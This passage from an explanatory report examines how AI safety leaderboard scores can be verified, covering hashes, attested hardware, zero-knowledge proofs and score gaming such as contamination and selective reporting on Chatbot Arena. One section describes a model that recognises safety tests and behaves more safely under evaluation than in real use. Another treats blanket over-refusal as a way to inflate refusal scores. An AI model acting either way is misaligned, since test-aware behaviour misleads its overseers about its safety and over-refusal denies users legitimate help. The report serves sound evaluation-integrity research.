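The number of signatures required determines how hard it is to cheat. If there are N witnesses and readers require M signatures, two conflicting roots can both be accepted only if at least

2M − N

witnesses sign both. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of eight signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. With a requirement of ten, at least five would have to cooperate with the publisher.

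This calculation assumes the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run 15 small, purpose-built devices, but one team, TrustFabric, is behind the network, and transparency.dev calls for more independent operators. Fifteen devices with the same software could share a fault. For a safety leaderboard, the witnesses should also not all be customers of the publisher or employees of the ranked developers.

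Witnesses do not read the records, so they would sign the root of a log full of invented scores as long as the log had not changed its past entries.

### What a matching hash proves

If a record matches a hash that the reader obtained independently, nobody has changed the record since the publisher released the hash. A valid signature also shows that someone with the publisher's key issued the record, and a witness's date shows that it existed by then. A matching hash does not show that the record was true, complete or well judged when the publisher made it.

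Suppose a model gives 60 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 6%. If the publisher deletes 20 of the unsafe answers and then hashes the record, the hash will match the altered record, and the published rate will be 40 out of 980, or 4.1%. If the publisher had committed to all 1,000 prompts beforehand, a checker could see that 20 were missing. But if the publisher kept all the prompts and changed 20 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" before hashing, both the hash and the prompt commitments would match, and a checker would have to re-grade the answers to find the problem.

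The next table shows which faults a hash can expose.

| What went wrong | Does checking the hash reveal it? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a verdict after publication | Yes, if the reader has the original hash | — |
| The publisher showed different records to different readers | Only if they compare roots or require witness signatures | — |
| The publisher left out some prompts | No | An earlier commitment to the full list |
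| The judge model made errors | No | Re-grading the answers |
| The publisher invented the answers | No | Re-running the test |
| A different model produced the answers | No | Proof of which model ran |
| The publisher or developer hid less favourable runs | No | A record of every run |

A mismatch shows that the record differs from the one used to make the hash, but the cause could be a program that saved the file in a new format. The publisher should therefore keep the exact original file, not only the evidence in it.

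Some designs deliberately don't verify the scoring. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a leaderboard on which developers can prove facts about how they trained a model. The leaderboard could also record an evaluation's inputs and outputs in a verifiable form, but it would not verify how the outputs were turned into a score. This lets it accept almost any kind of test, but to recompute a safety score, readers would still need the judge's verdicts and the rules for counting them.

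Hashes also help honest publishers. If a developer accuses a publisher of lowering a score after an argument, the publisher can produce the old record and use its hash to show that the score is unchanged. Without a hash, readers could not check which of them was right.

### Who uses hashes for AI test results

Open test harnesses already use hashes as version identifiers. Git, which programmers commonly use to store code, gives every saved version an identifier calculated by hashing. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry points*, the harness attaches the Git identifier of its own code to each set of results, along with details of the computer environment and of the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. Inspect lets a tester load an exact version of a dataset by its identifier, according to a copy of its changelog from Safety CLI.

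A re-runner can use these identifiers to fetch the right code and data, but they do not protect the answers or the score. Someone could edit the score in a results file without changing the Git identifier. The identifier also does not cover code changes that a tester never committed to Git. Git has traditionally used SHA-1, which is another reason to treat its identifiers as labels and use SHA-256 for the audit hash.

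GetAI, a small project, publishes evidence as well as identifiers. It tests models every week on eight general qualities, so it is not mainly a safety leaderboard, although some of its tests score whether refusals are appropriate. GetAI describes an "evidence bundle" for each trial, containing the inputs, outputs, judge verdicts, scores, a manifest in a fixed format, and a Merkle proof. Every day it publishes a Merkle root over that day's bundles.

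GetAI's *Audit any score in 4 steps* explains how to check a published score. The reader downloads a bundle and the daily root, hashes the manifest and compares the result with the hash stored in the bundle, then runs a program that follows the Merkle proof up to the root. People who don't want to install anything can use the fourth step instead, in which GetAI's own server does the check and reports the result.

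The procedure still requires trust in GetAI, although GetAI advertises it as requiring "no trust". GetAI controls the bundle, the root and the database that its server consults. If it replaced all three, a new reader would see a perfect match, and only someone who had saved the old root would know. The procedure involves no outside witness, and in June 2026 GetAI said it did not plan to build a public ledger linking its records in a chain. The code for the checking program was still private in April, so outsiders could not yet run that step themselves.

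The bundle's "SIGNATURES" file holds the hash of the manifest and, optionally, signatures from vendors. Anyone who edits the manifest can calculate a new hash, so the hash does not serve as a signature. It also covers only the manifest, so a checker has to compare the answers and verdicts with the manifest separately. GetAI does not list that comparison among its four steps, although its program may make it.

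GetAI acknowledges that a successful check does not make a score fair or its judging unbiased, and says that "cryptography only proves this is the score we computed". That slightly overstates the proof, because the hash shows which score GetAI published but not that a computation produced it. In June, GetAI used a single judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and marked every score as provisional. A reader can therefore have good evidence that GetAI has not changed a score but little reason to rely on the score.

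Other small projects offer parts of the same system. Assay keeps a public ledger of fingerprints of evidence packs, but each pack's author keeps the evidence, so readers can check an entry only if the author shares that evidence. A funding request for *proofbundle* on Manifund describes signed receipts for AI evaluations that people can check offline. The project was seeking money for an independent security review of its code, and it states that a receipt does not prove the evaluation was correct.

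It is unclear how many of the large safety leaderboards publish audit hashes. A buyer can check any one of them by looking for a hash or root beside each score, a date from an outside log, the format and hash function used, and a way to obtain the underlying records. A long identifier on a results page is not enough, because it may refer only to a version of the code.

The evidence itself still seems hard to get. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that the public has to trust the benchmark results in model releases without evidence. It recommends that developers and large leaderboards release their logs by default, with restricted access where needed. A hash can't replace those logs, because a reader who never sees a record has nothing to check against the hash.

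Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. GetAI publishes daily roots with no paying customers, and in June it put its judging costs at about a dollar a month. A large publisher would have to store more records and protect the dangerous ones, but the hashing would cost almost nothing. The publisher would also no longer be able to correct its table quietly. To fix an error, it would have to publish a new record and leave the old one in place, where a developer, a rival or a journalist could compare the two.

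## Proving which model was tested and that the test was run as stated

Correctly hashed records can still contain answers from the wrong model. A hosting company might have swapped in a cheaper version, or an engineer might have loaded the wrong file. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a developer could also invent the answers. Outsiders who can't see the model's weights would struggle to prove that it had.

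A scorer can reduce this risk by running statistical tests on a model's replies, using tamper-resistant hardware or cryptographic proofs, or letting a trusted outsider repeat the test. These methods differ mainly in whom the reader still has to trust.

### Statistical tests of a service

The cheapest check needs only the replies. Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and some save money by quantizing them, i.e. storing the weights less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test of whether such a service still behaves like the original. The checker sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. The similarity of two replies to a prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the service and the trusted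 copy is

distance = average similarity within the copy's replies + average similarity within the service's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, while replies from different sources match at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources were running the same model, the distance would be close to zero. The checker can test whether chance could explain a distance of 6 by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

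In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically caught quantized or watermarked models 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It always caught swaps between unrelated models, but it missed some swaps within the Llama family about a quarter of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial Llama services in summer 2024, at less than $1 each, and flagged 11, when they would have expected one or two by chance. Some services' replies differed more from those produced by Meta's weights than an entirely different model's replies would have.

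A leaderboard publisher that tests open-weight models through hosting companies could therefore rule out the worst substitutions for a few dollars. The check uses only text, so model size is no obstacle. Among the simulated models whose size is public, the largest had 70 billion parameters.

Closed models are harder to check because nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes tests that use a reference service in place of the weights, run on 16 models, including Claude and GPT models. Such tests can catch a reseller that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one. If the reference is the developer's own service, they can't catch a developer that has substituted the model there too.

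A provider that swaps in another model for only some requests is much harder to catch. If it does this for 10% of requests, the average reply moves only a tenth of the way towards that model. The distance is squared, so it falls to a hundredth of its full value, or 0.06 in the example above. The checker would need roughly 100 times as many replies to detect the swap.

*AgentProv* (2026) warns that a provider's own system prompt can change the replies enough for an honest provider to fail a text-based test for model substitution. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the provider what changed, but it doesn't prove fraud.

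A checker can verify a model more exactly if the provider reveals the random seed it used to pick each word. According to *DiFR* (2025), a shared seed makes generation nearly deterministic, so a checker with the weights can compare a reply with what the model should have written. This suits open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to give the checker the weights.

### Running a private test on a private model

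Attested hardware could let a scorer test a closed model without seeing its weights, and without showing the developer the test. It has a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and a chip that signs a statement of which software is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it as follows:

1. The sealed area starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and a hash of the software.
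2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test.
3. The software runs the test and releases only the overall result. A signed statement links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the prompts, and goes into a public log.
4. When the model later serves a user, the hardware confirms that its hash matches the audited one and signs each reply.

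This makes it much harder to invent answers, since the signed result has to come from a real run of the stated code.

Readers still have to trust the hardware's maker, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken several kinds of sealed hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different makers so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But then a flaw in any of the hardware could leak the model or the prompts.

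Readers also have to trust whoever approved the test. In this design the auditor shows its code and prompts only to a regulator, so the public can confirm that the approved test ran but not that it was a good one.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which appears to be the largest model in any published attested evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of ordinary inference on a graphics processor (GPU), but the prices in their table, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without the sealed area. At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would still cost only about $29, but they would take three days.

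The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, while its rate of toxic answers was about the same. The hardware can certify that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two are equally safe. The researchers expect GPUs with built-in protection to lower the overhead to as little as five times and to run the uncompressed model. When they wrote, however, this protection did not work across multiple GPUs, which the largest models need.

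### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's honesty. In the system that South and colleagues built, the developer does most of the work:

1. It converts the model into a large set of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is right, and publishes a hash of the weights.
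2. It runs the model on the test prompts as usual.
3. For each output, it generates a proof that weights with the published hash produced that output from that prompt.
4. It publishes the proofs with the score. With an extra proof, it can show that it calculated the score correctly without releasing the individual outputs.
5. If a user later doubts a reply, the developer can prove that it came from the same weights.

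Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation, as an old shortcut mentioned in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows. Suppose a server returns Y as the product of two large tables of numbers, W and X. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares Y × r with W × (X × r). If Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. When each table has 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while redoing the full product in the usual way takes about 69 billion. The checker has to see W, which in this example holds the model's weights. Systems that hide the weights need more complex methods, but they also rely on random checks.

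Generating the proof is the slow part. The largest language model South and colleagues tested had only 250,000 parameters, and each proof took 2,781 seconds. Every generated token needs its own proof, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 16 days unless several machines shared the work.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with several partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it can prove that a reply came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a high-end GPU, so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó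 un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not fully hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. At his estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, proving 1,000 replies of this length would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU.

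Lim and Yong save work by proving only part of the calculation. They divided the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks, committed to the values passing between them, and proved the two end chunks and three others chosen at random. If one middle chunk is false, this check has only a 1.9% chance of catching it. If a developer falsified 20 answers out of 1,000, with one false middle chunk in each, and checkers drew a separate sample for every answer, they would have about a 31% chance of catching at least one. The method is therefore a weak safeguard against small changes to a score. Swapping the whole model would be much easier to catch because it would probably make many chunks false.

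The random choice of which chunks to check also has to come from outside the developer. A developer that could generate it alone could keep altering its records until the sample missed the false chunk. Each attempt took Lim and Yong only 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2.

### What the new proofs cover

FlashProve and Sable prove only that a model produced a reply. For a safety score, a leaderboard publisher would also have to prove or publish the judge model's verdicts and the score calculation. The largest language model whose evaluation has been proved therefore still seems to be the tiny one that South and colleagues tested.

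Both systems also prove the outputs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary inference can change from run to run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but those tests don't show whether they refuse the same dangerous requests as the originals. A developer that proved a safety score for the whole-number version would also have to serve that version to users, or the score would be for a different model from the one they use.

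Song (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026) claims to prove replies from models running in the ordinary way, with rounding and random sampling. This would remove the problem, but the full proof covers only a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and Song acknowledges that part of the argument for its secrecy is unfinished.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but also accepts some less likely tokens. If it accepts enough of them, a developer could generate several replies that pass and submit the safest.

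Solberg also notes that FlashProve accepts truncated replies. This matters for safety scores because some models open with a refusal and then help anyway. If a developer cut such a reply after its first sentence, the proof would still be valid, but the judge would see only the refusal. A leaderboard could close this gap by requiring each reply to end with the model's own stop signal. Solberg built a competing system, so he has a reason to stress these gaps.

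The software could also have errors. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove its method secure, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Even a valid proof identifies only a set of weights, so someone still has to confirm that the published hash belongs to the model a developer sells under a given name.

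### Letting a trusted outsider repeat the test

None of this is necessary if readers trust an outsider who has repeated the test. The outsider needs more than an ordinary user account, which shows only the model's replies. Ideally, they would work on the developer's servers, hash the weights there, and confirm that customers get the same version with the same filters and system prompt. Running the private prompts on a machine that keeps no record of them would reduce the risk of a leak.

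An outsider can check a test on a model of any size, in the form that customers use. The computing costs no more than ordinary inference, though staff time could cost far more. The outsider can also investigate a strange result, whereas a proof only confirms it. But the outsider may have conflicts of interest and has to trust what the developer says about its own systems.

| Method | Whom or what the reader has to trust | Largest model so far | Computing cost |
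|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The reference copy or service | 70 billion parameters in simulations; also closed models of unknown size | Less than $1 per service |
| Attested hardware | The hardware's maker and whoever approved the test | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times ordinary GPU inference |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | 400 billion for replies; 250,000 for a language model's evaluation | About 70 to 95 times ordinary GPU time for FlashProve |
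| Trusted outsider | The outsider, and the developer's account of what it serves | No technical limit | Ordinary inference, plus staff |

Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026*, which FAR.AI hosted, considered it feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Such a proof would show whether the model in service is still the one that outsiders evaluated. Outsiders would judge whether the model is safe, and the proof would show when that judgement was out of date.

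### A developer that recognises its testers

A developer could give known testers a safer model than it gives everyone else. To check for this, a scorer can open accounts that the developer can't link to it, then use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the replies with those on its official account. The scorer doesn't need the model's weights, because it is only checking whether the accounts get the same treatment. It should use safety prompts, since a developer might change only how its service handles dangerous requests, but the developer will then have seen those prompts on two accounts.

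A developer could submit a safer model for testing and then give users a different one. A proof given only to the scorer wouldn't reveal the switch, because it would truthfully show that the safer model earned the score. South and colleagues say that an evaluation proof shows only that a model with that score exists. To detect the switch, ordinary users also need proofs or signed replies that match the hash of the tested model.

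Not every user has to ask for proof. If 10% of ordinary replies come from a different model, checking 29 random replies has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The developer must not know in advance which replies users will ask it to prove, or it could serve the right model only for those. It would also have to run a version of the model whose replies it can prove, because otherwise honest replies would fail too.

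A developer could get around these checks by using the same weights for everyone but adding stricter instructions or filters for testers. Song's system can hide the provider's system prompt from the checker, which protects a trade secret but could also hide a difference between what testers and customers get. Such a proof should therefore also show that both groups get the same hidden instructions. Attested hardware can cover filters as well, if they run inside the sealed area. An outsider with enough access could read the instructions and filters directly, provided the developer showed them all.

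### Biased judges and models that recognise a test

A biased judge model can pass every check that the test was run as stated. A proof or signed statement can show that the named judge graded every answer on the stated date under the published instructions, and that nobody changed its verdicts. It would not show whether the judge excuses answers written in its own developer's style. An outsider who repeated the test with the same judge would reproduce any such bias, but could detect it by checking the verdicts against human ones. Statistical tests can show whether a closed judge has changed between two editions of a leaderboard.

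A model that recognises safety tests is even harder to detect. It might refuse every request that looks like a benchmark but help with similar requests that look like ordinary work. Its weights, settings and filters would be the same in both cases, so hashes would match and proofs would pass. Comparing accounts wouldn't help either, because the model's behaviour would depend on the prompt, not the customer.

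Keeping prompts secret in attested hardware stops a developer from training on those exact prompts, but the model may still recognise their style and behave differently than it would in real use. A skilled outsider has the best chance of noticing this, by writing requests that resemble real use or by examining the model's reasoning. Failing to find a difference would not prove that there is none, because the model might recognise the outsider's requests as a test too.

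A proof of execution can't show whether the judge is fair, whether the prompts are a good sample of the harm they stand for, or whether the model behaves the same way outside the test. South and colleagues concede that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

But proofs can make later evidence harder to dismiss. In the design that Schnabl and colleagues propose, a user who gets a dangerous reply also gets a signed statement that the audited model wrote it. The user could show both to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something, and the developer could not plausibly claim that a different model wrote the reply.

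## How leaderboards change what developers do

Proofs and signed replies can show that a score is genuine, but a developer can earn a genuine score without making its model much safer. A ranking's value therefore depends on how developers raise their scores.

The case for ranking is that developers otherwise have little commercial reason to invest in safety. A buyer can see within minutes whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger plan a poisoning. Developers may therefore get little credit for spending heavily on safeguards and lose few customers if they spend nothing. If a public ranking lets buyers choose the safer of two similar models, and lets officials ask for a good score in a contract, safety becomes commercially worthwhile. Gray Swan's founder hopes that developers will then compete to improve. A bad rank may also help a company's safety staff argue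 for more time and money. Some publishers also tell developers which faults to fix, as FAR.AI did before its launch.

Bad ranks attract attention. The headline of a *Fortune* article on one edition of the AI Safety Index named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the worst performers (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

The case against ranking is that developers will improve the score rather than the safety it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, concludes that benchmark scores and safety metrics can improve while the qualities they are meant to measure remain uncertain. Safety scores seem especially exposed to this problem because a company may not find out that a model's safety was overrated until someone misuses it, whereas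 it would soon notice if the model were worse at coding than its score suggested.

### Training on the test

A developer can train its model on a benchmark's prompts, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that happen to contain them. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders usually check for it by rewording the prompts and seeing whether the model does worse.

That check misses much of the problem. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deliberately leaked a hundred items from a school mathematics benchmark to four models, training each model four times. The leak raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording, compared with items they had not leaked. It also raised accuracy by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. An audit that compares the original wording with a paraphrase would detect only the difference of 6 points. The researchers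 estimate that about 76% of the effect is invisible to such an audit, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. (A figure above 100% would mean that the models gained more on the paraphrases than on the leaked wording.)

An audit that finds no contamination is weak evidence that a model has not seen the test. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on two public benchmarks and found no sign that prior exposure had helped any of them. But the rule they had set in advance for claiming contamination would detect a ten-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time.

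These were tests of ability, where a model that has memorised the answers scores higher without being any more capable. Training on a published safety test can make a model safer. If a developer trains a model to refuse 500 published requests and it then also refuses paraphrases of them, people who reword those requests will get no help. The score is still misleading if the model helps with dangerous requests unlike the published ones, so checking it requires requests that differ in substance, not just in wording. Opoku and Banahene cite an example from mathematics, in which other researchers wrote new problems to match an old benchmark. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others did about as well as before.

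The main remedy is to keep test items private and replace them regularly. Replacement is needed because testing a closed model reveals the items to its developer. A publisher that also has a public set can write the private items on different subjects within the same area of harm. A model whose safety training was too narrow should then do worse on the private set than on the public one.

### Refusing too much and choosing flattering settings

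A developer can easily raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse anything that mentions a dangerous subject. The best defence is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one, as FORTRESS does, because a model that reacts only to alarming words will get one of each pair wrong. The publisher can then count the pairs in which the model gets both right. A model that refuses all 100 harmful requests and 40 of their harmless partners has a perfect refusal score but only 60 correct pairs.

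Developers can train on published pairs as well, so some pairs should stay private. A publisher should also include ordinary questions from people such as nurses and pest controllers, whose work involves dangerous subjects. A model could learn to recognise the style of the benchmark's harmless prompts and still refuse to answer these people.

A developer can also enter a version or configuration that scores higher than the one customers get. In spring 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the entry came second, but users noticed that the released model lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had labelled that version "experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should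 have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They added the released version to the leaderboard and said they would change their rules.

Reiter (2025) describes a similar dispute about a coding benchmark, on which OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model than an outside researcher got. Reiter says OpenAI's changes to the test could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

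A developer could raise its score on a safety leaderboard by adding a stricter system prompt or an extra filter that only the scorer encounters. A publisher can guard against this by testing the version and default settings that customers get, naming both beside the score, and testing again after release. If a developer wants credit for an optional safeguard, the publisher can list the model with that safeguard turned on in a separate row.

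### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

A developer can improve its rank without changing a model after seeing its score, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so it isn't a safety leaderboard, but the same tactic could work on one.

In an Arena "battle", a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from their wins and losses. A 17-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

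*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers had tested unreleased models under false names and did not have to publish the scores. Meta had 27 such variants on Arena's main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

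The researchers also tested how much a developer could gain by entering more than one model and publishing only the highest score. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In either case, a developer that published only the higher score would have gained several places.

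Private testing also gave developers more of the prompts that Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which is the same problem as training on close copies of a safety test.

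#### The conflict of interest and the operators' reply

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm. Arena ranks Cohere's models, so the company stood to gain if people trusted its competitors' ranks less. The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models to Arena, and says they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles. Competing on Arena helped them find the problem, but it is also a reason to check the disputed points closely.

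Arena's operators, then called LMArena, disputed several of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. They also say they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard and says they were part of the experiment. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that it is "a positive thing" if early testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences.

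At least one of these disagreements is mostly about which models count as open. The operators put open models' share of the data at 40.9% and dispute the claim that it was only 8.8%. Singh and colleagues report a similar figure of 8.9%, but it covers only fully open-source models. They report another 29.7% for open-weight models, which brings the total to 38.6%.

The operators also point out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and they are right that the difference could easily be due to chance. But a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from chance differences, so the result also supports the paper's argument.

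The size of the benefit is less clear. The paper says in one place that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures are inconsistent, and the operators say the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive.

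### How much luck the best of many variants adds

The arithmetic behind selective reporting is the same for any leaderboard. Suppose a developer tests n equally good variants, and each score differs from the true value by random error with a bell-shaped distribution. The highest score will on average be too high by roughly the point on the standard bell curve below which a fraction

(n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25)

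of results fall. For ten variants the fraction is 93.9%, and the corresponding point is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For 27 variants it is 97.7%, or about 2.0 standard deviations. The last column below applies this to an invented safety test with 500 prompts and variants that all truly fail 4% of the time. It treats their errors as independent.

| Variants tested | Average luck in the best score | Chance that at least one lands in the luckiest 5% | Average failure rate of the best variant |
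|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 40% | 2.7% |
| 27 | 2.0 standard deviations | 75% | 2.3% |

With 27 variants, the developer could report a failure rate more than 40% below the true one without altering a single answer.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the dispute about Arena. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, close to the operators' estimate of 11. After 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. The operators' estimate is therefore plausible for long tests, but the benefit can be larger in short ones.

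Real variants are rarely equal, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the random error in their measured scores, the best of 27 would on average score about 31 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be real. The operators are right that private testing helps developers find better models, at least as judged by Arena's voters, but the published score should not include the half that is due to luck.

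As new votes come in, the average error shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. If a winner's score was 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 would bring the average error down to about 7 points. Counting only votes cast after the developer chose its winner would remove the average error.

Safety benchmarks usually have a fixed set of prompts, and rerunning the same prompts would not correct the inflated score of a model variant that happened to suit them. The publisher needs new prompts for the final score.

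### What Arena changed

The next table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Yes for public models; a developer can still withdraw an unreleased one, and Arena gives it the results privately |
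| Set a public limit on private variants | No fixed limit beyond Arena's capacity |
| Remove open and closed models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Give more battles to models with uncertain scores | Mostly equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every removed model | Yes, for models retired from battles |

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if the votes were collected before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. In its first reply, LMArena had planned to use the label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. For early releases on Arena, developers must now confirm in writing that they tested the model they intend to release, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs from the tested one. These rules deal well with cases like Llama 4 Maverick, but a developer can still test 27 unreleased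 variants and choose the best.

Publishers of safety leaderboards could record every run they carry out or host, including practice runs, and show the developer's number of runs beside each score. Putting the records in a public log would stop anyone from deleting a bad run later. Buyers could then see how often a company had used AILuminate's practice test. Some companies might practise less as a result, which would be a loss if practice helps them make their models safer. Publishing only the number of runs, and using fresh prompts for the official score, would keep most of the benefit of practice.

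If all the prompts are public, a developer can still try hundreds of variants on its own computers without the log recording them. Private prompts prevent this, so a ban on withdrawing scores works best with a private test.

### Testing whether a lead survives hidden variants

Readers of existing leaderboards usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, published a method in September 2026 that does not require this number. It calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. The method has four steps:

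1. Divide the model's lead over a chosen rival by the standard error of that lead. Call the result z.
2. Assume that the developer tested k variants and that none is truly better than the rival. The case most likely to produce a false lead is the one in which all are exactly as good as the rival.
3. Calculate the chance that the best of the k would show a lead of at least z.
4. Find the largest k for which this chance is no more than 5%.

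In its simplest form, the chance in the third step is

P = average over G of [1 − Φ((z − √r × G) / √(1 − r))ᵏ],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point, G is random error that all the variants share, and r is the correlation between the variants' leads over the rival. If r is close to 1, the variants rise and fall together, so trying more of them hardly helps. If r is 0, each variant is a fresh chance to be lucky. Nobody outside the company knows r, so Yang and Chen calculate k for a range of correlations and plot the results as a curve.

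For example, suppose one model fails 2% of 500 prompts and its rival fails 5% of another 500. The lead is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.16, so z is 2.59, above the 1.64 required by an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction divides that 5% by the number of attempts and needs no assumption about correlation. With this correction, the lead would still be significant after ten hidden variants but not after 27, which would require a z of 2.90.

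Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by ability. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers, the higher model's lead failed the ordinary test, even assuming nobody had tried any hidden variants. Most neighbouring ranks therefore didn't reliably show which model was better. Readers seldom get the information they need to notice this. A review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used margins of error or statistical tests when comparing results.

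The top model's lead had a z of 2.61. It remained statistically significant with up to 11 hidden variants under the Bonferroni correction, or 13 to 17 if the variants were about as similar as related models that the researchers could examine. At one of those levels of similarity, allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs reduced the limit to eight. In a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead had a z of 3.01 and remained significant with up to 27 hidden variants.

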